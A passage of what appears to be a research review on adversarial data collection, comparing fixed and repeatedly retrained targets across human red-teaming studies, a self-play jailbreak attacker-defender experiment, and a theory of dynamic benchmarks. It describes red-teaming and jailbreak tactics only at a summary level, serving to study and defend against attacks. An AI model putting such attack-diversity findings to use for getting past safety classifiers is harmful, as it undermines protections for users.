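The response was also slow. If numerical attacks made up the same proportion of the training data, round 1 supplied more than 6,000 of them, yet workers used the tactic nearly as often in round 2. This suggests that a broad tactic can persist after training on far more examples than a small batch would contain.

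It's also unclear what the models learned from the attacks. Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa on the workers' statements without the passages, so it had no way to tell whether a statement followed from its passage. It still scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, compared with 48.9% and 44.4% for the normal version. A model could therefore get most of the improvement over guessing from how workers phrase true and false statements. This is close to the worry at Redwood that its classifier had learned to recognise strange wording. Nie and colleagues take the result as a sign of how hard the attacks were, which may also be right.

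In the hate-speech project the target was always a RoBERTa model, but the instructions changed every round. From round 2 on, annotators created half the entries by editing another entry just enough to reverse its label. They made these edits without seeing the model's prediction, which probably lowered the model's error rate compared with round 1, when they always saw it.

The new instructions may also have improved the data. Vidgen and colleagues tested models on round 4's attacks and averaged the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries. A model trained only on round 2's entries scored 74.9, almost as high as the fourth target, which scored 76.0 after training on the existing datasets and three rounds of attacks. A model trained only on round 4's entries scored 69.6. If data were useful mainly because it came from attacks on a more recent target, we'd expect the model trained on round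 4's entries to score higher.

The fall in the overall error rate from round 2 to round 4 came entirely from harmless entries, where the error rate dropped from 39% to 24%. The target missed 30% of hateful entries in round 2, 35% in round 3 and 32% in round 4. (The paper's text swaps the table's two labels, but the breakdown by type of hate fits the table.) Annotators' agreement about what counted as hate also fell, from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Redwood's contractors also drifted towards doubtful cases, but in this study the instruction to imitate real posts might explain the drop in agreement.

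The project's one direct observation of people repeating a tactic came in round 2, when some annotators reused fixed sentence patterns and changed only the group they mentioned. They did this partly to cover many groups and partly to exploit a weakness as much as they could. The researchers found that the model easily learns to classify a pattern after training on many copies of it. This supports the idea that retraining can stop repetitive attacks, at least when the repetition is this literal. But the researchers banned the patterns before the next round, so we don't know whether annotators would have given them up anyway.

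Even if nothing else had changed between rounds, a falling error rate would only show that the target improved as it trained on more attacks. Training on the same number of attacks collected against a fixed model might have improved it just as much. Nie and colleagues found that, in equal amounts, examples from later rounds helped RoBERTa more than examples from earlier ones. Supporters of frequent updates would predict this, but in the later rounds workers were also attacking RoBERTa instead of BERT. To separate these explanations, a second group of workers has to attack a target that never changes, as in the longer experiment by Wallace and colleagues.

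### A randomised study of one round

The experiments so far tested whether updating the target produces better adversarial data. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adversarial data is better than ordinary data in the first place. Workers were randomly assigned to write questions to fool BERT, questions to fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model to attack. All three groups used the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled a model.

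For each passage, the researchers then took as many ordinary questions as there were questions that had fooled BERT. This gave them two training sets of about 11,300 questions each, which differed mainly in whether the writers had tried to fool a model and succeeded.

Training on adversarial questions usually improved results on adversarial tests from earlier work. RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 6 to 10 percentage points more often after training on the questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. But ELECTRA gained nothing from training on the questions people had written to fool it, which is the situation closest to the retraining loop.

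On nine of twelve other question-answering datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones, and on six the difference was more than ten points. On biomedical questions, for example, it got 35% exactly right after ordinary training and 24% after adversarial training. When each kind of question was added to a larger set of existing data, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%.

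Part of the reason seems to be that workers avoided the kinds of questions BERT answered well. In samples of 1,130 questions, 209 of those that had fooled BERT began with "who" or "when", compared with 368 of the ordinary ones. Training only on questions that had fooled BERT made this worse. BERT usually did better on the other datasets after training on a random selection of the adversarial group's questions, including those that had failed to fool it. This supports keeping failed attacks in the training data, as Nie and colleagues did.

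The study ran for one round and never updated its target models, so it isn't direct evidence against frequent retraining. Updating them might even have corrected the imbalance, because workers would have had a reason to ask about dates again if the retrained model had got worse at them. The results are mostly good news for a developer who cares only about resisting the same kind of attack, but they give reason to doubt that adversarial training will make a model better in general.

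### Imitating the attackers

Adversarial data from people is also expensive. Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 over seven months, including pilot studies, on their single round. A program that could predict what attackers would write next might replace some later rounds.

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on data from Adversarial NLI. They took a BERT classifier trained on the human attacks from round 1, generated imitations of those attacks, and trained the classifier on the imitations as well. They tested it on the human attacks from rounds 2 and 3, which neither the classifier nor the generator had seen. The generator, T5, was no better at the task than the classifier, so any gain had to come from the imitations themselves.

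They used two methods. In the first, direct imitation, the generator is given a passage and a label and learns to reproduce the statement that a human attacker wrote for them. It then produces up to 100 new statements for each passage. This is simple, but the new statements often don't fit their labels. For example, a statement labeled "definitely correct" may be false.

The second method, guided imitation, is meant to keep the label correct as the generator writes. A small classifier predicts the label of the unfinished statement from the generator's internal activations. After each word, the program adjusts the generator's weights to make the intended label more likely and to keep the text close to the human original. It restores the weights before the next example. The result is often a recombination of existing attacks. For example, the generator combined a statement about population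 growth in Nassau County with one about a resort called Crystal Mountain, producing the claim that Crystal Mountain's population had grown.

| Training data, after the existing datasets | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from round 1 | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus direct imitations | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| The same, plus guided imitations | 43.4% | 39.9% |
| The same, plus attacks with words swapped for synonyms | 27.9% | 30.3% |
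| Human attacks from rounds 1 and 2 | 41.6% | 38.4% |
| The same, plus guided imitations of both rounds | 48.1% | 42.8% |

Imitations of the round 1 attacks helped about as much as a real second round with 45,000 human examples and cost far less. Swapping words for synonyms, a standard way to generate attacks automatically, didn't have this effect. Adding imitations to two real rounds worked best.

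These are still low scores for a task on which guessing gets 33%, and the 43.4% score has a standard error of about three points. The version of RoBERTa that wasn't given the passages scored in the same range, although it had trained on attacks from all three rounds. The imitations may therefore have mainly taught the classifier how workers tend to phrase things.

The results on hate speech were weaker. There, Sinha and colleagues measured how often the classifier scores a random hateful entry higher than a random harmless one. Guided imitations of round 2 raised this rate from 0.78 to 0.80 on round 3 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on round 4, but both gains were within the margin of error. Direct imitations didn't help on either round.

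The method also produced many mislabeled examples. When the researchers checked 100 examples of each kind by hand, the label was correct for 78% of the guided imitations and only 39% of the direct ones. The direct imitations still improved accuracy, which the researchers found surprising and can't explain.

Ordinary accuracy also fell. On one standard inference test, it dropped from 86% to 77% after training on the human attacks, and to 66% after the guided imitations. Nie and colleagues had seen almost no drop on the same test when they added round 1's attacks to BERT's training data, probably because they mixed the attacks with the existing data. The imitation study instead trained on the existing data, then the human attacks, then the imitations, so the classifier could forget what it had learned earlier.

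A bigger obstacle to frequent retraining is the number of human attacks the generator needs. The direct method raised accuracy on round 2 from 32.5% to 36.5% when it had about 1,000 examples to imitate, but lowered it to 30.8% when it had 500. A developer who retrains after every few hundred attacks would have to pool several batches for this method to help, or use a generator that learns from fewer examples, as later work on variants of single jailbreaks does.

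The most important limitation is that nobody attacked the new classifiers. The attacks from rounds 2 and 3 were several years old, and people had written them to fool RoBERTa models. Someone attacking one of these classifiers directly could look for whatever the imitations had left out. The guided method mostly recombines known attacks, so it may be a good way to give a model more practice with a tactic it learns slowly, but it's unlikely to produce a tactic that no human attacker has used.

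## A twenty-round comparison of a fixed and an updated model

Wallace and colleagues ran the comparison that the shorter projects lacked. For twenty rounds, one group of workers attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round, another attacked a model that never changed, and a third wrote examples without a model to attack. Among studies with human attackers, this still seems to be the most direct test of whether updating the model produces better training data.

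### The three groups

The task was again natural language inference, deciding whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Twenty rounds on the scale of Adversarial NLI would have been extremely expensive, so Wallace and colleagues used only ten paragraphs, which far fewer sentences could cover thoroughly.

Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, or 11,000 in total, which is about 1,100 per paragraph. A round took about 24 hours, so daily retraining is practical even when people write and check all the examples.

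The fixed-target group tried to fool the original RoBERTa model throughout. The updated-target group tried to fool a version retrained on everything the group had written so far, which is close to the schedule Redwood later proposed. Comparing the fixed-target group with the no-model group shows the effect of giving workers a model to fool, and comparing it with the updated-target group shows the effect of the updates.

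Each group had its own workers, so no worker could learn a tactic in one group and use it in another. However, any difference between the groups could partly reflect differences between their workers.

### How often workers fooled the target

The fooling rate stayed roughly level against the fixed target and fell against the updated one. This fall is easier to interpret than those in the earlier projects, because the paragraphs stayed the same and the fixed-target group served as a control. If workers had got tired or run out of ideas, we'd expect the rate to fall against the fixed target too. So retraining probably made the model harder to fool, at least on these ten paragraphs.

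The rate against the fixed target stayed level, as we'd expect if workers could keep reusing whatever had worked before. But it would also have stayed level if they had found new tactics at a steady pace, so this doesn't prove that they reused old ones.

The fooling rates also don't measure which group wrote better training data. Workers in the fixed-target group never faced a model trained on their own examples, so we don't know how often they would have fooled one. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained models on each group's data and compared their scores on an expert-curated test set.

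### Ordinary data led first

For the first four rounds, training on sentences written with no model to fool gave the best results. By the end, the updated-target sentences gave the best results, and RoBERTa trained on them answered 84.4% of the test correctly, compared with 93.2% for people.

The early result fits the one-round study by Kaushik and colleagues, where ordinary questions often made better training data than adversarial ones. A small adversarial dataset may mostly target the first few weaknesses that workers found and leave out much of the ordinary task. Wallace and colleagues argue that the benefits come from running many rounds, because together the rounds can cover many of the things a model needs to learn. If they are right, experiments that stop after one to three rounds will tend to underestimate the method's benefits.

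The number of rounds and the amount of data grew together, though. Each group had written 2,200 sentences after four rounds and 11,000 after twenty, so the reversal may have needed many updates, or just more sentences. The experiment compares only nineteen updates during collection with none. A fourth group, with one update after 5,500 sentences, would have helped to separate the two explanations. It would also have shown whether most of the benefit comes from the first update or two, as it did in the hypothetical example with five tactics.

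### What "26% fewer errors" compares

In the best-known result, models trained on the updated-target data made 26% fewer errors than models trained on non-adversarial data. This reduction is the combined benefit of having a target and updating it, though it's easy to misread as the benefit of updating alone.

An accuracy of 84.4% means an error rate of 15.6%. If that is 26% lower than the error rate with ordinary data, then ordinary data gave an error rate of about 21.1%, or an accuracy of about 78.9%. Accuracy was therefore about 5.5 percentage points higher with the updated-target data.

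Wallace and colleagues plot the fixed-target result for RoBERTa but don't state the number. They give all three numbers for a retest in which they trained a second model, ALBERT, on the same data.

| Training data | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| No model to fool | About 78.9% (calculated) | 83.1% |
| Fixed target | Plotted, not stated | 84.6% |
| Updated target | 84.4% | 85.8% |

On ALBERT, the updated-target data led the fixed-target data by 1.2 points. That is about 8% fewer errors, much less than 26%. The fixed-target data led the ordinary data by 1.5 points, so having any model to fool helped at least as much as updating it. The paper's text implies that updating helped more on RoBERTa than on ALBERT. If the fixed-target data also came second on RoBERTa, the difference there was between 1.2 and 5.5 points.

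The retest on ALBERT matters because workers wrote the adversarial sentences to fool versions of RoBERTa, so the sentences might have been useful mainly for fixing RoBERTa's particular weaknesses. They also helped ALBERT, but the lead of updated-target data over ordinary data was only 2.7 points, about half as large as on RoBERTa. Some of the benefit may be specific to the model that workers attacked, although ALBERT also had less room to improve because it did better on ordinary data. The RoBERTa result is probably more relevant to a developer who attacks and retrains the same model, and the ALBERT result to someone who wants a dataset for later models.

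A gap of 1.2 points is also small for a test of this size. Judging by the files in tasksource's *dadc-limit-nli*, a public copy of the data, the expert test set has fewer than 1,000 sentences, so the gap amounts to a dozen sentences at most. At an accuracy of around 85%, the standard error of a single score would be at least 1.1 points. That overstates the uncertainty about the gap, because both models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. Still, the ALBERT result alone seems to be weak evidence for updating.

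Wallace and colleagues ran significance tests on the differences between the groups. Such tests can help rule out luck in training or in the choice of test sentences. But they treat the collected data as fixed, so even a clear result wouldn't show that three new groups of workers would finish in the same order.

### What the workers wrote

The updated-target sentences were harder, more varied in their words and sentence structures, and less likely to contain annotation artifacts than sentences written with no model to fool. They also tended to be more complex. An annotation artifact is a pattern that lets a model predict the label without understanding the paragraph. For example, workers who need a false sentence might often add "not" to a true one, and a model can then learn to treat "not" as a sign of falsehood.

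These differences make sense given how the groups worked. Workers with no model to fool could keep writing obvious sentences, even with about 1,100 to write on a single paragraph. Workers facing a model that already handled those sentences had to write less obvious ones to earn a bonus. In the updated-target group, this became harder each round because the model had trained on the group's earlier successes.

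Artifacts should also become rarer as the model learns to rely on them and workers exploit that. dmz hoped that frequent updates would remove telltale signs at Redwood in this way. The results are encouraging for that argument, but Wallace and colleagues emphasise the comparison with ordinary data. Workers also have a reason to avoid obvious sentences when the model is fixed, so much of the difference might have appeared without any updates.

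Varied wording doesn't always mean varied tactics. A worker can use one tactic, such as making the reader count people, in hundreds of sentences that share few words, and two different tactics can produce similar sentences. The diversity measures are consistent with workers abandoning tactics that had stopped working, but they don't show how many examples the model needed before a given tactic failed.

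### What adversarial examples cost

Wallace and colleagues paid about twice as much for an adversarial example as for an ordinary one. Their main comparison uses the same number of sentences in each group, which favours adversarial data because the price of 11,000 adversarial sentences would have bought about 22,000 from the no-model group. The extra sentences might have closed some of the gap, though not necessarily all of it, since they would still have been about the same ten paragraphs.

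This objection applies to adversarial data in general and is much weaker against updating. Both the fixed-target and updated-target groups had to fool a model, so a developer who has already decided to pay for attacks saves little by not updating the target. Retraining adds a computing cost, but it is small for models like RoBERTa. Updating also makes successful attacks rarer, so if workers depend on bonuses for fooling the target, the developer may have to raise their pay to keep them.

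How much longer adversarial examples take to write depends heavily on what workers must do. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned paid workers to different ways of writing questions about Wikipedia passages. In the adversarial condition, workers got a bonus for fooling the model but could also submit questions that it answered correctly. They took a median of 61.5 seconds per question, only about 8% longer than the 57.2 seconds for workers who weren't trying to fool a model.

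It was so low partly because hardly anyone succeeded. The target was one of the strongest question-answering models of its day, and only 1.86% of the adversarial questions were valid and fooled it. The median time per confirmed success was 81 minutes. Workers who weren't trying to fool the model took more than three hours per success, so trying helped, but a developer would still have needed a lot of worker time to collect successful attacks.

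*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) is by people who attacked a question-answering model in a competition. One annotator there needed about 25 minutes per successful attack.

Bartolo and colleagues also tried to make the work cheaper by having a program suggest questions, which workers could accept, edit or reject. Across their experiments, this made workers more than 30% faster and raised the fooling rate more than fivefold. But a higher fooling rate didn't always make the questions better for training. In one condition, workers had no target to fool, but the program showed them suggestions in order, starting with those the question-answering model did worst on. About 4% of their questions fooled the model, more than twice the rate for people attacking it without help. A new model trained on these questions still did worse on every adversarial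 test than one trained on the unaided attacks. On a set of other question-answering datasets, it scored 54.3 on a word-overlap measure that runs from 0 to 100, while the model trained on unaided attacks scored 58.8.

In that condition, the program was trained only on ordinary questions, which may explain why its suggestions were poor material. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a collection method by how many successes it produces per hour. The same caution applies to updating the model, which lowers the fooling rate but may still improve the data.

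### Outside tests and other limits

The updated-target data gave no advantage on test sets from outside the experiment. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) cites Wallace and colleagues among the studies showing that adversarial collection doesn't necessarily improve performance or robustness. That is a fair description of the outside results, but Wallace and colleagues' main result was still positive, because the method helped on the expert test.

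The narrow task may explain this, since eleven thousand sentences about ten paragraphs can teach a model a lot about those paragraphs but little about other texts. In the comparison by Bartolo and colleagues, where workers saw many different passages, training on 2,000 adversarial questions gave a score of 58.8 on other datasets, compared with 52.0 for 2,000 ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues, using larger training sets, had found the opposite on most of the outside datasets they tried. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that adversarial data helps most when there isn't much data, perhaps because it is more varied. That is hard to reconcile with the early lead of ordinary data in the twenty-round experiment, so the benefit may also depend on the task.

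Updating might matter more or less on a broader task. With only ten paragraphs, twenty rounds of attack might find most of the sentences that cause errors, and retraining could then fix a large share of those errors. On a broader task, the same number of attacks would leave more of these sentences undiscovered. But workers would also have more new tactics to try when an old one stopped working, and an updated target should help most in that case.

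The researchers collected data only once for each group, so a few especially inventive people in one group might have affected the results. Repeating the whole experiment with new workers would be the best way to check, but it would roughly double the cost.

For safety purposes, the biggest limitation is probably the choice of test. The main result measures how well a model answers expert questions, whereas Redwood wanted to know how hard a classifier was to break. The updated target became harder to fool, which is good evidence that repeated rounds improve resistance to the attackers who took part. But the main comparison doesn't include new red-teamers attacking the final fixed-target and updated-target models. Models that differ by one or two points on expert questions could differ greatly, or not at all, in how well they resist attack.

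### Later experiments

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with human attackers and newer models. Researchers have continued to work with people, but they have mostly tried to make attacks easier to produce. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), for instance, describes a German hate-speech dataset whose annotators got help finding new examples. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024), a study of people writing trick questions with a language model's help, leaves continually changing models to future work.

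The public copy of the data labels the sentences by round, so anyone could train a current model on the three sets and redo the comparison. This would show whether the old sentences still help, but it wouldn't replicate the experiment, because workers chose those sentences in response to RoBERTa's mistakes and a current model makes different ones. A current model might also get most of the expert test right without further training, which would leave little room for the three sets to produce different scores.

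*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) provides a looser parallel outside adversarial training. People compared a model's outputs, and a second model learned to predict which ones they would prefer. On one summarisation task, the researchers either collected all the comparisons on the original model's outputs or kept collecting new ones as the model improved. Human judges preferred the model trained with continued collection 71% of the time. On tasks that changed only style, the two methods worked about equally well, possibly because those tasks needed very little data. Fresh data may therefore matter mainly when training changes the model enough to make old data less relevant.

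*LoopTool* (2025) trains models to use software tools, with a program that writes new examples based on the current model's mistakes. Performance rose steadily over repeated rounds. When the researchers instead kept retraining on the original dataset, performance levelled off by the second round and fell after the third. This comparison can't separate the benefit of responding to the current model from the benefit of having new examples at all. The twenty-round experiment included a fixed-target group to separate the two.

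### A language model attacking itself

The closest extension to newer models replaces the human attackers with a language model. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had the same model play both attacker and defender. It rewrote requests to make them harder to handle, then had to refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones. A separate classifier decided which side won, and the researchers rewarded that side. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. The defender changed continually during training, so there were no separate rounds.

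For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, then had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. Against the fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacks used the same tactic, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of those against the changing defender. They calculate that the attacker used the equivalent of 1.9 tactics against the fixed defender and 4.6 against the changing one. Counting tactics measures repetition much more directly than word diversity does, and the result fits the prediction that an attacker facing a fixed target will keep using whatever works.

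The attacker with the fixed target also came to follow its instructions less reliably. It was supposed to keep harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, but by the end it did so only about 60% of the time. Redwood worried that more updates would push contractors towards doubtful examples. Here the attacker drifted away from valid examples when the defender stayed fixed, even though the researchers rewarded it for staying faithful to the original request.

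But updating the defender wasn't enough to make the attacks diverse. Before each move, the model by default wrote out reasoning that the other side couldn't see. When the researchers removed this step, the attacks became the least diverse of all, even though the defender was still being updated. An attacker under pressure to change tactics may need some ability to plan before it can find new ones.

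To test whether their method produced a better defender, Liu and colleagues compared it with training on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives the attack success rates for disguised harmful requests from three test sets against the largest Qwen model.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 16.9% | 74.2% | 13.1% |
| Fixed set of attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 8.3% |
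| Changing attacker, private reasoning | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.6% |
| Changing attacker, no private reasoning | 4.7% | 30.8% | 3.1% |

Both defenders that trained against a changing attacker did better than the one that trained on fixed attacks. Removing the private reasoning made the attacks much less diverse but made little difference to the defender. A defender may benefit from attacks that target its current weaknesses even if those attacks are repetitive. That would still favour updating, but for a different reason from the one Redwood gave.

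This comparison is less controlled than the one with human workers. The fixed attacks came from an existing dataset, not from the attacker that had trained against a fixed defender, so whether the target changed is not the only difference between the second row and the last two. Training against a changing attacker also used about 50% more examples and took 44% to 48% more time. Adding ordinary conversations to keep the model useful reduced the advantage. Success rates on WildJailbreak were then 50.5% with training on fixed attacks and 37.2% with training against the changing attacker.

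These test sets also contain fixed attacks. Against X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several turns of conversation and adapts to the model's replies, the success rate on the largest Qwen model fell only from 76% to 66%. The success rate of a simpler adaptive attack, which repeatedly rewrites a single request, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The defender was trained only on single-message attacks, which may be why it improved so little against longer conversations.

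## A mathematical model of why progress can stop after a few rounds

Few teams can afford twenty rounds of human attack, so it is useful to know in advance whether more rounds are likely to help. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Ali Shirali, Rediet Abebe and Moritz Hardt mathematically analyse an idealised dynamic benchmark, a dataset that people keep extending by attacking the latest model. They prove that the error falls steeply at first but can then stay at the same level however long the process continues.

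### The set-up

The theory covers classifiers that give one of two answers, such as "injury" or "no injury". It assumes a population of inputs *D*, which contains everything the developer cares about, and a perfect classifier *f* that gets all of it right. The developer starts with ordinary data *D*₀, which may have a different mix of inputs from *D*. Each round has three steps:

1. The developer fits a classifier *h*ₜ to the current training data. The fit is imperfect, so *h*ₜ may get up to a share ε of that data wrong.
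2. Annotators find everything in *D* that *h*ₜ gets wrong, and return these inputs in proportion to how common they are.
3. The developer mixes the original data and the errors of every model so far in equal parts. This mixture is the training data for *h*ₜ₊₁.

At the end, all the models vote on each input, and the final error is the share of *D* on which the majority is wrong. The theory assumes each batch is unlimited in size, so it can't be used to compare large batches with small ones.

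The first model may already have an error of only ε, but that isn't necessarily good enough. A classifier that is right on 95% of the population can still do badly in use if most of the inputs it receives come from the other 5%.

### Why the error falls at first

If ε were zero, each new model would be correct on every input that an earlier model got wrong. No two models would share an error, so a majority vote among three would always be correct.

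When ε is small but positive, the models can share only a few errors. Suppose *D*₀ matches *D*. The first model is wrong on at most ε of the population. Its errors make up half of the second model's training data, so the second model can repeat at most a fraction 2ε of them, and both are wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the population. The same reasoning gives 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote fails only where at least two models fail, so its error is at most 11ε². If *D*₀ differs from *D*, this limit rises by 8ε times a measure of the difference.

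For ε = 1%, the limit is 0.11%, a ninefold improvement. For ε above about 9%, 11ε² is larger than ε, so the guarantee is no improvement on the first model. The "three rounds" in this result include fitting the first model, so they involve only two batches of attacks.

### A population on which progress stops

Shirali and colleagues then prove that more rounds can't guarantee a much lower error. For any number of rounds from three upwards, and any weights in the mixture or the vote, there is a population and a permitted sequence of models for which the vote's error never falls below ε²/8. The proof gives all the models one small set of errors in common and lets their other errors change from round to round.

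Their construction works for a population of 200 equally common inputs with ε = 20%. Each model gets ten inputs wrong, always including input 1.

| Model | Inputs it gets wrong | Share of its training data it gets wrong | Errors of the vote so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5% | 10 inputs (5%) |
| 2 | 1 and 11 to 19 | 7.5% | Input 1, with ties on 18 others |
| 3 | 1 and 20 to 28 | 8.3% | Input 1 (0.5%) |
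| 10 | 1 and 83 to 91 | 9.5% | Input 1 (0.5%) |
| 11 | 1 to 10 again | 17.7% | Input 1 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 1 and 83 to 91 again | 14.3% | Input 1 (0.5%) |

Model 2's error rate of 7.5%, well within the 20% allowance, is the average of its error rates on the two halves of its training data. One half is the original population, of which it gets 5% wrong. The other half is model 1's ten errors, of which it repeats one, or 10%.

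The vote's error drops from 5% to 0.5% with the third model and then stops improving. Annotators report input 1 every time, but it is only one of ten errors in each batch, so it never exceeds 10% of the training data. A model that is allowed to get 20% of that data wrong can keep misclassifying input 1. Reweighting whole batches doesn't help, because input 1 makes up 10% of each one.

From model 11 on, the models also start to repeat old mistakes. Inputs 2 to 10 were in the training data, and models 2 to 10 got them right, but these inputs are now such a small part of the mixture that model 11 gets them wrong again. Shirali and colleagues call this a form of catastrophic forgetting, and it happens here even though training is cumulative.

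The construction requires a type of classifier flexible enough to label 8/ε² inputs (200 in this case) in every possible way. But a similar floor also provably holds for a very simple type, which can only pick out up to two stretches of a number line, so the problem can arise without very flexible models.

"Stall" refers to the order of magnitude, though. The three-round limit of 11ε² is 88 times the floor of ε²/8, so the theorem doesn't rule out substantial gains between the two.

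### Designs that can do better

In the hierarchical design, the developer runs three rounds as before and treats the vote of the resulting models as one combined model. Annotators attack it, and the developer adds the errors they find to the original data and runs another three rounds. They repeat this process once, and the final answer is a vote among the three combined models.

In the 200-input example, the first combined model is wrong only on input 1, so the next batch of errors contains only that input. Input 1 then makes up just over half of the next model's training data, so a model with a 20% allowance has to learn it.

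When *D*₀ matches *D*, the hierarchical design's error is provably at most 543ε³, and a construction shows that the design can't guarantee an error below ε³/2. The combined models already have errors of order ε², but the next models learn those errors only to within a multiple of ε, so the overlap shrinks by one factor of ε, which gives ε³ rather than ε⁴.

This design guarantees strictly more progress in the sense that ε³ is less than ε² for small enough ε. Its practical advantage is less clear, because with the proven constants its guarantee beats the three-round one only if ε is below about 2%, and beats the floor for ordinary rounds only if ε is below about 0.023%. The true constants may be much better, since the proof adds up worst cases. The design also takes nine rounds of fitting in a fixed order. Running the three groups in parallel wouldn't work, because annotators might report the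 same weaknesses in each.

Shirali and colleagues also consider boosting, a standard method that gives more weight to inputs on which the combined model does worse. With ε = 20%, their formula for the remaining error, exp(−(1 − 2ε)²*t*/2), falls below 0.5% after 30 rounds, which means no errors in a population of 200. They consider boosting impractical here because it requires reweighting the whole population, most of which the developer never sees. A developer could still approximate it by giving extra weight to examples of any tactic that has survived several updates.

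### Unreliable labels

The results so far assume that every input has a definite right answer. Suppose instead that 10% of inputs are labeled by coin toss, and that ε is 1%. The first model gets about half of these inputs wrong, which is 5% of the population, and its other errors cover at most about 1%. At least five-sixths of the errors that annotators return therefore come from the coin-toss inputs, which make up at least 47% of the next model's training data. Shirali and colleagues prove that these inputs remain a substantial share of the training data for a number of rounds proportional to their share of the population divided by ε.

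This could also explain the doubtful examples in the human projects. Redwood's contractors had an incentive to make injuries vague, but in the theory, doubtful cases accumulate even if annotators report errors impartially, because no model can get them right consistently. Checking labels should reduce the problem. When Wallace and colleagues checked their labels, they discarded adversarial examples slightly more often than ordinary ones.

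### Two simulations

A floor that exists for some sequence of models might rarely matter in practice. Shirali and colleagues tested how often it does by simulating the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, and on 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, an inference dataset. They trained a base classifier on each dataset, which reached 73% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68% on SNLI, and kept only the examples it got right. This ensured that a classifier of the same design could get all the remaining examples right.

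In an experiment without human participants, the researchers trained a new network in each round and gave more weight to the examples that earlier networks had got wrong. They ran this 100 times on CIFAR-10, for 25 rounds each, and 50 times on SNLI, where they report on errors after 20 rounds. On both datasets, the average error of the networks' vote levelled off above zero. The researchers plot the error levels but don't give exact figures.

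They infer from the steady spread between runs that good and bad runs stay that way. That seems doubtful for the early rounds, because on CIFAR-10 the error at round 4 hardly predicted the error at round 25 (correlation 0.18, not statistically significant). A better predictor was how closely the early rounds resembled the theoretical bad case, in which the vote also makes any error that two models share. Its correlation with the final error was 0.46 on CIFAR-10 (measured at round 4) and 0.68 on SNLI (measured at round 6). So shared errors seem to be part of why progress stopped.

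The networks had about 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, far fewer than even Redwood's classifier. They couldn't fit their training data well, so ε was probably large. A much bigger network might memorise all the examples, and the simulated error would then be close to zero.

### What this means for repeated tactics

If input 1 stands for an attack tactic, that tactic accounts for a tenth of the successful attacks on every model in the example and never stops working. A more common tactic couldn't survive in the same way. If it accounted for 60% of the attacks on the first model, like tactic A in the five-tactic illustration, it would make up at least 30% of the next training set. With a 20% error allowance, the next model would have to get at least a third of those examples right. So the theory suggests that retraining will reduce the most common tactics first, while less common ones may last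 indefinitely.

But the theory leaves out Redwood's main argument for frequent updates, which is that they push attackers to be more inventive. The theory's annotators return a complete and representative account of the current model's errors every time, and they don't choose tactics, get tired or repeat what worked yesterday. Updating still helps in the theory, because after the first batch the annotators would have nothing new to report about a fixed model.

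Several of the assumptions look different for a large model retrained on all past attacks:

- Cumulative training matches the theory well, and the floor holds for any weighting of the rounds.
- A perfect classifier may exist for clear cases, but probably not for borderline ones.
- A large model may get every training example right and still have a sizeable ε, because ε refers to all inputs of the kinds in the mixture, including ones the model hasn't seen. It may not stay constant either, since the offensive-language classifier of Dinan and colleagues learned less from each new round.
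- Human red-teamers find only some of the errors. Shirali and colleagues point out that assuming perfect annotators makes their negative results stronger, but it also means that the three-round guarantee may not hold with real ones.
- Developers usually deploy the newest model and not a vote among all of them.

The last difference may matter most. Every model in the 200-input example has an error of 5%, including the twentieth, so the whole improvement to 0.5% comes from voting. The theory doesn't guarantee that the newest model gets better. Its guarantee on ordinary data weakens with each round, because the original data is only 1/*k* of the *k*th model's training mixture, and the model could be wrong on up to *k*ε of that data. With ε = 1%, the twentieth model could get 20% of ordinary inputs wrong. Giving ordinary data a fixed share of the mixture would prevent this.

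### Twenty rounds of gains

The continued gains in the twenty-round experiment are consistent with the theorem, which shows only that progress can stall after three rounds. Real training doesn't pick the least helpful model that the rules permit. The dataset also grew with each round, and a larger sample can improve a model even if the theoretical mixture stays the same.

RoBERTa's final error on the expert test, 15.6%, was also far above the floor. If ε were about that size, the floor would be 0.3%. But the experiment doesn't show that gains would have continued indefinitely. Wallace and colleagues stopped at twenty rounds because performance on their validation sets was beginning to level off.

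### What other theory adds

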